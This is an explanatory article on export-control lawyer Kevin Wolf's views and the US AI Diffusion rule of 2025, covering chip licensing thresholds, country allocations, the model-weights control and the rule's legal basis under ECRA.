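# Kevin Wolf on the US AI Diffusion rule

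## Kevin Wolf and the background to the rule

Kevin J. Wolf is an American lawyer who specialises in export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave a country and who may receive them. From 2010 to 2017 he was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, responsible for licensing policy at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. On 15 January 2025, BIS published its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or AI Diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and lower-risk buyers. It also introduced the first US export control on model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves. The Trump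 administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Wolf has worked on export controls since 1993, both in government and as a lawyer for companies. At Commerce he was one of the main drafters of the Obama administration's Export Control Reform, which significantly changed US controls on defence trade with allies, according to *Kevin Wolf*, a profile by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He also represented the department on the committee that reviews foreign investment in US companies for security risks. The law firm Akin announced his move there in January 2017 (Akin, 2017). Akin's *Kevin J. Wolf* says his work includes advising US semiconductor and other high-technology companies on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, and defending companies under investigation for breaking them.

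He is also a former non-resident senior fellow at CSET, according to the centre's profile. Several CSET alumni joined the Biden administration and worked on the chip controls that led up to the AI Diffusion rule, as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts.

In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2024) told the commission, which advises Congress, that he speaks for himself and not for any client when he testifies. His firm, however, advises AI and technology companies with a stake in the rules. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him in October 2022 for the ChinaTalk podcast episode *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, told listeners that Wolf represented many of the firms affected by the new chip controls. This work gives Wolf a close knowledge of how a rule affects exporters, but it also means his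 clients have an interest in what he thinks of it.

### How an export control works

Wolf summarizes export controls in one sentence, which he says sums up his whole career, in *Getting Export Controls Right, With Kevin Wolf*, a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. (ITIF posted the episode in October 2023, but Wolf describes a September 2022 speech as having happened "this year", so the conversation dates from late 2022.) He says the controls govern three verbs and four types of things. The verbs are export (sending an item out of the country), reexport (sending it from one foreign country to another) and transfer (passing it to a new user or use within the same foreign country). The things are commodities, which are physical items; software; technology, which here means information on how to do something; and sometimes services,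 the help that people give. Governments regulate these movements to specific destinations, end uses and end users in order to serve national security or foreign policy.

A company with a chip to sell works through the sentence in steps. It first establishes whether US law covers the item. Anything leaving the United States falls under some US regulation, but the EAR also cover certain foreign-made items if they contain enough US content or were made with US technology, software or equipment. The second test is the foreign direct product rule, which reaches extremely widely in semiconductors. Akin reported an example Wolf gave in July 2023, in which a single American tool in a factory with a hundred foreign ones taints every wafer on the production line.

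The next step is to classify the item. The control list gives each listed item an export control classification number (ECCN); the most powerful AI chips, for example, come under ECCN 3A090. The exporter uses the number and the destination to determine whether it needs a licence. An unlisted item can still need one. In his 2024 testimony, Wolf distinguished list-based controls, which name particular commodities, software and technologies, from end-use controls, which cover unlisted items bound for a specific purpose, and end-user controls, which apply to named entities. An ordinary commercial part may therefore need a licence for one customer but not for another in the same country.

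If a licence requirement applies, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which allows the export without an individual licence on certain conditions. If none applies, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a policy set in advance for that kind of item and destination. The policy matters as much as the requirement, because a presumption of denial makes the requirement close to a ban, while a presumption of approval makes it mostly a matter of paperwork and delay.

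Wolf told Schneider that BIS issues nothing until at least the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy have reviewed and cleared it, and that this process can produce inconsistencies. The other departments can also block a proposal. In 2023, Commerce proposed letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one already on the market there, but according to a person The Wire China interviewed, the other three departments and the White House refused.

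### The change in what "national security" means

How export controls work depends on what they are for, and Wolf spends much of both interviews on how their purpose changed. During the Cold War, he told ITIF, the United States and its allies used them to contain the Soviet bloc. Afterwards the purpose narrowed. By 1996 there were four multilateral arrangements, whose members agreed on lists of items with some identifiable connection to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or conventional arms. Members would generally allow exports of commercial items for commercial uses.

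Wolf says his team at Commerce began with a weapon and worked backwards to the commercial components it depended on. For example, some of the microwave circuits in a military aircraft's radar also had good uses in 5G telephone networks, so the officials looked for the performance thresholds that mattered to the radar and controlled the circuits on that basis. They kept trade policy out of these decisions, and the office's mantra was that it did not pick winners and losers. It would refuse a sale worth billions if the buyer posed a danger to US forces, and it would not refuse a licence just because the sale was economically insignificant. The officials considered economic impact only to check that the government controlled no more, and no less, than it needed to.

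China's policies put this approach under strain. Wolf dates the change to about 2015, with the "Made in China 2025" industrial programme and growing evidence that Beijing was drawing commercial companies into modernising its military. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which gives BIS its main authority. The Act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that the older lists missed but that were essential to national security. Wolf complained to ITIF that neither Congress nor the first Trump administration defined national security in this wider sense, and that there were almost as many definitions as people in the debate. He credits Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, with the first coherent answer. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Sullivan called computing a "force multiplier" and said that staying a couple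 of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The controls followed within weeks. In August 2022 the government had already told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and on 7 October BIS published a broad rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, with a presumption of denial for China. That week Wolf told ChinaTalk that the new rules were "a transformational and fundamental shift in the definition of national security", as quoted in Akin's *ChinaTalk Podcast Features Kevin Wolf on New Tech Export Controls* (2022). Nvidia responded with modified chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS banned those too and extended the restrictions to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth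 memory, which AI chips need, and applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. By then officials also feared that Chinese buyers were getting chips through other countries, including the Gulf states, and in January 2025 they issued the AI Diffusion rule. A companion rule on due diligence for chips took effect on 16 January, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

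The shift Wolf had in mind in 2022 was in how far removed a controlled item could be from a weapon. Under the older approach, an official could ask whether a chip was hardened against radiation or worked at a frequency used in military radar. The October 2022 rule covers items several steps further from the weapon. Modern weapons need an ecosystem with advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, and those chips need certain equipment and software, and people to service them. Each step is a reason to control the next, even though, as Wolf stressed, the overwhelming majority of uses for all these things are commercial.

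Wolf approved of the rule on the whole. He told Schneider that it answered a real and specific threat from China, that it was "really quite thoughtful", and that it was not an attempt to decouple the two economies broadly. His reservations were about procedure. BIS had put parts of the rule into force immediately and without public comment, so companies had no chance to point out unintended consequences, which he found "awkward". But he understood why, since the bureau described the matter as an emergency and advance warning would probably have set off stockpiling. He was confident about the rule's results only in the short and medium term. Akin's *NY Times Quotes Kevin Wolf on China Chip Ban* quotes him as saying in October 2022 that the long term would depend on whether allies imposed similar controls. He told ITIF that most observers expected them not to, but that he was optimistic. By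 the end of January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to impose similar but narrower controls.

Schneider also asked Wolf whether the true aim was a lasting economic edge, and he replied that nothing in the rule pointed that way. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, disagrees. He told The Wire China in 2025 that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the controls were really about economic competition. They were answering slightly different questions, since Wolf was reading the text of a regulation and Ball was judging the motives of people in Washington. Still, Wolf's longer account shows why the argument was bound to arise. If the government controls computing power because so much else depends on it, the controls slow both a rival's military and its economy, and readers can't tell from the rule's text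 which effect its drafters wanted more.

### What is on record

Wolf appears to have published nothing under his own name on the AI Diffusion rule. No signed alert, article, interview or press quotation about it has been found. He or his firm may have submitted one of the 67 comments in the docket that BIS (2025) opened for the rule, and he may have discussed it at a conference, where remarks are often not transcribed. His Akin profile does not mention the rule, but this is weak evidence because its list of speeches and publications stops in May 2024.

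The available material on the rule consists of two unsigned client alerts from Wolf's firm, Akin. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) summarised the rule on 14 January 2025, and *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* covered the May 2025 announcement. These alerts should not be treated as Wolf's own, because Akin's trade practice includes several other former BIS officials. Kinney Recruiting's *Akin Expands International Trade Practice* lists Matthew Borman and the bureau's former chief counsel Opher Shweiki among them.

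His own statements concern export controls more generally. Many of them argue for plurilateral controls, which a group of producer countries adopts together. The main ones since 2021 are these:

| Date | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2021 | Testimony, US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | National security objectives of export controls |
| 14 January 2022 | Comments for the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, with Emily Kilcrease and Jasper Helder | US-EU coordination |
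| 1 May 2022 | Article in *WorldECR*, with Emily Weinstein | A new plurilateral control regime |
| October 2022 | Interview, ChinaTalk | The October 2022 chip controls |
| Late 2022 | Interview, ITIF | Export controls and China |
| December 2022 | Written comments, UK Parliament | Export controls and Russia |
| 13 December 2022 | Co-written article, *Lawfare* | The October 2022 chip controls |
| 28 February 2023 | Testimony, Senate Banking Committee | Strategic use of export controls |
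| 11 May 2023 | Testimony, House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Review of BIS |
| June 2023 | Article for a South Korean trade security agency, with Weinstein | Legal authority for plurilateral controls |
| 23 May 2024 | Testimony, US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Limiting the flow of key technologies to China |
| 20 November 2025 | Witness, House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Chipmaking tools and their components |

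Only the last of these postdates the rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) lists its subject as chipmaking tools, and no written statement by Wolf from that day has been found. Medill on the Hill's news report *House Committee Warns Export Control Loopholes Are Accelerating China's Chipmaking* (2025) reports that he spoke about staffing at BIS.

Akin's press notices report shorter remarks by Wolf. Akin's *Reuters Quotes Kevin Wolf on Allies' Tensions Around US Chip Restrictions* (2023) concerns Japan's chip controls, and Akin's *Kevin Wolf Quoted on Need for Trade Alliance to Control Exports* (2023) concerns a proposed alliance on exports to China. An undated video interview with *Foreign Policy*, which Akin summarises, covers plurilateral controls. The remark closest to the AI Diffusion rule dates from September 2024, four months before the rule. BIS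 had just put controls on quantum computers, with exceptions for certain allies. In Akin's *Politico and Reuters Quote Kevin Wolf on New U.S. Controls* (2024), Wolf calls the controls "novel" because they required a licence worldwide, for the parts, technology and software as well as the machines. The AI Diffusion rule would also combine a worldwide requirement with exceptions for allies.

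## How the rule controlled chips and model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the AI Diffusion rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Akin summarised the rule's strategy in three parts: a worldwide licence requirement, exceptions where the risk of diversion is low, and security conditions where it is higher. Diversion means that an item ends up with someone other than the approved buyer. Exporters followed the usual steps, starting with classifying the item and ending with applying for a licence if no exception fitted.

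The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, two days before publication. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, the same day that public comments were due, and data centres had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security standards. Wolf had found it awkward that the 2022 chip rule was issued without prior public comment. This time companies had four months to respond, but only after BIS had written the rule. Jake Sullivan said agencies had worked on it for eight months and considered private-sector input, while the Semiconductor Industry Association called it "rushed", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* (2025). An official told reporters that further delay would have led to stockpiling. BIS also said it would count exports from 13 January against the new caps, which reduced the gain from ordering early.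 Before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

### Which chips needed a licence

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which the rule defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet by the number of bits. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

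Nvidia advertises the most powerful version of its H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,832, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia's data sheet also lists a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but that figure doesn't count under the rule.

The worldwide requirement also covered chips with a lower TPP, down to 1,600, if their performance per area of silicon was high enough. Weaker data-centre chips stayed under the older regional controls. BIS also widened an existing exception so that powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, could go to most of the world without a licence.

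Before the rule, a seller of H100s needed a licence to sell to certain countries of concern, or to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies operated. The rule extended the requirement to every buyer in every country. It also extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide, so a chip made in Taiwan with US technology and sold to a buyer in Brazil needed US authorisation. BIS said it went this far because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and because a worldwide requirement would let the government see where advanced chips were and who was using them.

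### Three groups of countries

The exporter next had to determine which of three groups the buyer fell into. The first was the 18 AIA countries. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. Every other country, including Poland, India and Brazil, fell into a middle group, and most of the rule's new provisions were for this group.

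BIS considered both a company's location and where the company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. A company in Germany could use the licence exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) only if it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in AIA countries or the United States, so the German branch of an Indian company needed some other authorization.

A qualifying buyer could receive any number of chips without a licence after signing a one-time certificate. The buyer had to promise not to pass the chips to companies based or located outside this group, and not to rent them to such companies for training a model covered by the new weight control. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

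Another exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covered the supply chain. Chips and servers often pass through several countries before they reach a customer, and requiring a licence at each border would have slowed production. The exception let private companies outside the embargoed countries receive chips to develop, produce or store controlled products, but not to train AI models. They had to account for the chips entering and leaving each facility and update the records at least every six months. These shipments did not count towards any country's cap.

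A day after publishing the main rule, BIS narrowed both exceptions. For the main chip categories, they now applied only if an "approved" or "authorized" company had designed the chip, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule. BIS was worried that designers might misdescribe a chip to the factory making it.

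#### Small orders

The third new exception, Low Processing Performance, let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26,900,000 TPP (total processing performance) in a calendar year. That equals about 1,699 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each, which matches the White House's figure of roughly 1,700. Export Compliance Daily reported that the White House said orders of this size made up the "overwhelming majority" of orders and did not count against the country caps.

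The limit applied to each ultimate parent company across all its suppliers, so a buyer could not get more chips by ordering through subsidiaries or from several sellers. The chips also had to go directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. Sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s. But the exception relied on the buyer's own certification of how much it had already received, so ten companies with hidden common ownership could have collected 17,000 chips a year unless BIS found the connection.

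#### Country allocations

A larger order for a country in the middle group needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its allocation, then refuse further applications. Every country had the same allocation, 790,000,000 TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100%, but no country was listed for this increase when the rule came out.

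The allocation limited the total number of chips installed in a country, rather than setting a new quota each year. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, nor did chips that had since failed or left the country. BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited the licence to one year, presumably to prevent anyone from reserving part of a country's allocation without a real sale.

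The rule's text is unclear about whose purchases used up the allocation. A French company building a data centre in Brazil fits both the clause that presumes approval for buyers based in AIA countries and the clause that applies the cap to shipments to Brazil. In the preamble, which explains the rule, BIS applies the cap only to buyers based outside the AIA countries.

### The two kinds of validated end user

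Large data centre operators could also avoid the country allocations by becoming validated end users, which BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips without separate licences. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion rule split it in two.

A company based in an AIA country or the United States could apply to be a universal validated end user. One approval let it build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, provided it notified BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new site. The rule set no fixed limit on the number of chips the company could have, but required it to keep certain shares of its computing power in certain places.

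A US operator with the equivalent of one million H100s (about 15.8 billion TPP) would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them, or half, in the United States. It could have placed at most 250,000 (25%) outside the United States and the AIA countries, with no more than 70,000 (7%) in any one country there, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use the full 250,000. The other 250,000 could have gone to AIA countries. A French operator of the same size would have faced the same 25% and 7% limits but would not have had to keep half its chips in France.

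Because the limits were percentages, an operator could expand abroad only by expanding elsewhere too. To add 7,000 chips in a country where it had already reached 7%, it had to add 100,000 in total. This served the aim Sullivan described to reporters of keeping the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States or the countries of its closest allies.

A company based outside the embargoed countries could instead apply to be a national validated end user. It needed a separate approval for each country, each with its own cap that rose over time. The table compares this cap with the other limits on the middle group. The H100 figures are the TPP divided by 15,832 and rounded.

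| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with full increase | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, third quarter of 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| The same, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
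| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Each company had its own national cap, and chips shipped under it did not count against the country's allocation. Several approved operators in one country could therefore have held far more chips than that 50,000-chip allocation. From the third quarter of 2025, a single national operator could have had 80,000 H100s in a country where the US operator in the example could place only 70,000. BIS set the national caps to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

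In return for these quantities, operators had to accept detailed supervision. They had to:

- meet a federal security standard for sensitive government data, with an outside assessor certifying this every year;
- have no windows in the core server areas, and have guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
- end their dependence on advanced chips and certain network equipment from companies based in embargoed countries, including China;
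- bar anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country from unescorted access;
- report their chips to BIS twice a year, facility by facility.

Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers and show they could verify that the chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal took to reach nearby secure servers, since the delay sets a limit on how far away a chip can be.

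Approved operators needed further permission to train a model covered by the weight control anywhere outside the United States and the AIA countries, or to rent out computing power for such training to a company based outside them. They could still run finished models for customers anywhere the rules for US-based computers allowed.

### Why weights are different from chips

A cap of 50,000 makes sense for chips because BIS can count them, ask where they are and inspect them, and a buyer who illegally obtains one chip has only that chip. A cap on the number of copies of a model would achieve little, because model weights are a file. Anyone who obtains one copy can easily make more and send them anywhere, and no later enforcement can reliably get them back.

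BIS relied on this difference to justify a stricter policy for weights. It called the risks from "even one case of diversion" extreme, and gave the example of a terrorist organisation that might gain permanent access to everything a model can do. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks. An adversary cannot easily reproduce the weights, because although BIS noted that a model's design is often public or can be reverse engineered, producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. The two halves of the rule therefore depended on each other, since a control on weights would do little against a country that could buy the chips to train its own model.

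### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The rule created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The count includes later training such as fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with more data. The rule includes a sample calculation for a simple network. Running one piece of data forward through a model with N weights takes 2N operations, and working backwards to correct the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces takes 6ND. By this formula, a model with one trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

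BIS based the control on the amount of computation used to train a model because that is a reasonable proxy for what the model can do, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. Weights of models below that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable ones, so controlling them would not work. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, at about 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so it covered no existing model.

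The chip caps alone did not keep other countries below this threshold. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, a cluster of 50,000 H100s performs 10^26 operations in about two months. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could therefore have trained a model that the United States considered too dangerous to export. BIS aimed to keep such countries behind the frontier, which it expected to keep advancing.

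#### Open weights

BIS exempted models whose weights anyone can download. Published information is generally outside the EAR's controls. BIS also justified the exemption by saying that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that it judged the benefits to researchers, small companies and governments to outweigh the risks for now.

Two further exemptions followed from this one. A developer could train an open model further and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10^25, but the control list gives the higher number.) BIS also exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open model, since there would be little reason to steal the weights of a model weaker than a free one.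 As a result, the real threshold could rise above 10^26 whenever someone published a stronger open model, and the US government couldn't control when that happened because the developer could be in China or elsewhere abroad.

#### The objection about smaller developers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objected that any licence requirement for weights discourages smaller developers. This is hard to accept for a company training a model from scratch in early 2025, because even with 1,700 H100s running at the same 40% of peak speed, it would need nearly five years to reach 10^26 operations. BIS expected the whole rule, including the chip controls, to produce only about 800 additional submissions.

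The objection is stronger for companies that build on other people's models. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the computation used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add all the computation used to train it. A start-up could do one hundredth of the training needed to reach the threshold and still exceed it, because it had used text from a closed model that had already reached 10^26. The clause exists because developers can cheaply copy some of a powerful model's abilities by training on its output. But a start-up might be unable to find out how much computation went into a competitor's closed model, and would have to ask BIS for a classification or risk breaking the rule.

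### Who could receive controlled weights

Only one licence exception, AIA, applied to the weights. It let developers send them to companies based in the AIA countries or the United States, including those companies' facilities elsewhere, as long as the facility was outside the embargoed countries and met the security standards. One of these standards required the operator to store the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data. If someone could extract the weights over a network connection within six months, another standard required the operator to restrict that connection to a narrow interface for purposes such as running or fine-tuning the model.

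BIS would presume denial when the recipient was based outside the United States and the AIA countries. One passage in the preamble applies this presumption to every application, but the binding text limits it to those recipients.

Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. In the diffusion rule, BIS waived the licence requirement for sharing model weights with permanent employees of companies based in the United States or an AIA country, so a US laboratory did not need a licence for each foreign researcher on its permanent staff.

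#### Models trained abroad

A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that had never been in the United States. It treated a data centre as a factory and its chips as major components. If the chips were subject to US controls, so were the weights of any above-threshold model the data centre produced. A French laboratory that trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia chips could have shared the weights with a German company under the AIA exception. To send them to an Indian company, it would have needed a US licence, which BIS would probably have refused. Further training on uncontrolled chips did not exempt the model.

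#### The warning to cloud providers

A foreign company could also rent computers in the United States through a US subsidiary and train its model there. Giving the subsidiary the finished weights is not an export, because they stay in the country, but the subsidiary could then send them to its parent within minutes. BIS addressed this with a "red flag", official guidance on signs that a transaction may break the rules. It told cloud providers that helping to train a controlled model for a company whose parent was outside the United States and the AIA countries created a substantial risk of an illegal export, and that they might be liable for aiding it. The provider should ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

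The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A company in Brazil could send questions to the most advanced US model and build products on the answers, as long as the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

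## Legal authority and the burden on allies

BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the executive branch very broad power over exports. The Act directs the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whoever moves them, and BIS exercises most of that power. The Act does not limit licence requirements to hostile countries.

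A policy statement at the start of the Act lists the purposes of the controls, which include keeping items out of weapons programmes and terrorist attacks, preserving US military superiority, protecting human rights and carrying out foreign policy generally. It says the government should use controls only to the extent necessary, and only after fully considering their effect on the US economy. The government should also keep checking whether they damage US leadership in science and manufacturing, which the Act treats as a national security interest in itself. According to the statement, multilateral controls are the most effective kind, and unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective.

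In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the passage about leadership and concluded that US companies might need to build large data centres abroad. It also quoted the Act's call for controls "tailored to focus on those core technologies" that could seriously threaten national security. In one of the two paragraphs BIS cited for this, Congress began the same sentence by calling multilateral controls the most effective, but BIS left that part out.

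### Regional stability

Each entry on the control list has one or more official reasons for control, and the reason affects which exceptions an exporter can use. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted, BIS created the worldwide chip requirement by amending its "regional stability" controls. BIS also put model weights under these controls. They were traditionally for items that could upset a region's military balance, but BIS had already used them for its chip restrictions on China. An older exception had let some controlled chips go to a large group of countries without a licence. Those chips lost the exception because it didn't apply to worldwide requirements imposed for reasons other than national security, such as regional stability.

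Section 1758 of ECRA, on "emerging and foundational technologies", has its own process. Wolf testified in 2024 that the section's only standard is whether a technology is essential to US national security. Before imposing a control, officials must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. They must also take public comments. The control should become multilateral within three years, unless there is a good reason to keep it unilateral.

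BIS had already avoided this process once. In October 2022 it said the China chip rule was too urgent to wait for comments under section 1758. Wolf found it ironic that the bureau's first major controls on such technologies met the "spirit and purpose" of the section but not its letter. The case for putting the weight control under section 1758 is at least as strong, since the control covered models more powerful than any then in existence. But BIS cited regional stability in explaining the control and never mentioned section 1758. It could therefore put the control into legal effect before taking comments, and it had no deadline for getting other countries to join. BIS did consider some of the same questions, such as whether foreign developers had comparable models, but it did not have to show the public its answers first.

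### Whether the rule went beyond the Act

A worldwide licence requirement covers many harmless sales, such as chips for a bank in Lisbon, but this alone does not show that BIS exceeded its powers. Wolf told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in May 2024, eight months before the rule, that licence requirements always cover more exports than the government means to refuse. The government wants to see an export before it happens because it may know things about the buyer that the seller does not.

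The country caps are harder to defend in this way. Wolf takes a presumption of approval to mean that the government should grant a licence unless it has information suggesting diversion. Once Portugal had used up its allocation, BIS would have refused the next Portuguese buyer without any such information. Its justification was that enough chips in one country could train a frontier model, whoever owned them. ECRA allows controls on items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. Applying this to Portugal is hard to justify as policy but probably lawful, because the Act leaves such judgments largely to the executive.

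The weight control raises the question of whether a file of numbers is an "item". BIS classified weights as technology, which the EAR define as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. BIS describes an AI model as software, and nobody can use the model without its weights, so the definition fits reasonably well. If a court disagreed, it could still treat the weights as software, which the Act also covers. However, some members of Congress seem to have thought the law was unclear. Wolf's 2024 testimony links to the announcement of a bipartisan House bill to give the administration authority over exports of advanced AI systems. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the rule. The sponsors may have wanted to remove doubt about a power that BIS already had.

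BIS had a weaker legal case for applying the foreign direct product rule to weights, which could bring a French laboratory's model under US law even if no American had worked on it. Wolf counted ten such rules by May 2024, so BIS had plenty of precedent. But the connection with the United States weakens at each step from tool to chip to weights, and the reasoning has no obvious limit. By the same reasoning, BIS could next claim authority over a drug that the French laboratory designed with its model.

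A company making these arguments in court would have had a difficult case. ECRA exempts BIS from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require agencies to publish proposals and take comments, and from the parts that let courts review whether a decision was reasonable. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged BIS's decision to put it on the Entity List, the bureau's list of restricted foreign companies. A federal appeals court held that the company had to show a clear violation of the statute, and declined to suspend the decision. Nobody is known to have sued over the AI Diffusion rule, and before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

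### The complaint about procedure

Industry objected to how BIS had made the rule as well as to its content. According to Export Compliance Daily, the National Foreign Trade Council said BIS appeared to have worked "outside of standard rulemaking procedures", which it saw as part of a pattern in the Biden administration's last days. Nvidia said officials had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review". John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that such a large change came days before a new administration and without "meaningful input from industry". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that her department had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers, and Sullivan pointed to the eight months of meetings.

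The complaint fails legally because ECRA exempted BIS from the standard procedure and no law required Congress to approve the rule first, although Congress can overturn new rules. The complaint about quality is more convincing. Officials can listen to companies for months without showing them a draft, so both sides may have been telling the truth. A company that hasn't seen the text can describe its business, but it can't point out that two clauses conflict. Public comments tend to catch mistakes like the rule's unclear treatment of a French company building a data centre in Brazil. Raimondo conceded that "no rule is perfect" and said she expected the next administration to make changes after hearing from the public.

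One official justified not waiting by telling reporters that US models were between six and 18 months ahead of China's and that "every minute counts". The official also recalled that, before strict controls took effect, Huawei had stockpiled enough chips to supply its telecom base stations for years. This is a good argument for limiting chip exports immediately, but a much weaker one for immediately controlling model weights, because no existing model had reached the threshold and there was nothing to stockpile.

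### What Wolf told Congress and the commission

In *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, Wolf (2023) told a House subcommittee that an export control is effective if the buyers of concern cannot get the item from anyone, including foreign sellers. He considers it counterproductive if foreign competitors earn the money that American companies must give up and use it to out-innovate them. He said uncertainty alone can cause this, because customers who cannot predict US policy start removing even harmless American parts from their products.

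He told the commission a year later that the motive of US policy on China was national security, in the broader sense he had described in 2022. Most people he met at conferences in allied countries did not believe this. He reported hearing the line "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Many assumed that Washington wanted to help American companies. Wolf disagreed, but he warned that any control meant only to help US industry would eventually hurt it, because no ally would adopt such a control and foreign companies would therefore take the business.

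Wolf favours plurilateral controls, which several countries apply together. He still accepts unilateral controls in some cases, for example to keep surveillance equipment from human rights abusers, to protect soldiers, or where the United States has a unique advantage in a technology that it needs to control. He thinks unilateral controls almost always work at first, then become less effective as foreign manufacturers learn to do without American tools.

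Many allies would also have to change their laws, which are largely built around the four multilateral arrangements of the 1990s. In 2023 Wolf listed three powers that BIS had under ECRA but allied governments did not have to the same extent. BIS could control items outside the multilateral lists, restrict what US citizens do even without a direct link to weapons of mass destruction, and act against particular companies for broad security reasons. In 2024 he said that no other country had copied the US restrictions on dealing with Entity List companies or on servicing advanced chip factories in China. He proposed a full-time envoy to persuade allies and 16 possible incentives, from easier visas to G7 membership, though he admitted that most of the incentives were probably bad ideas.

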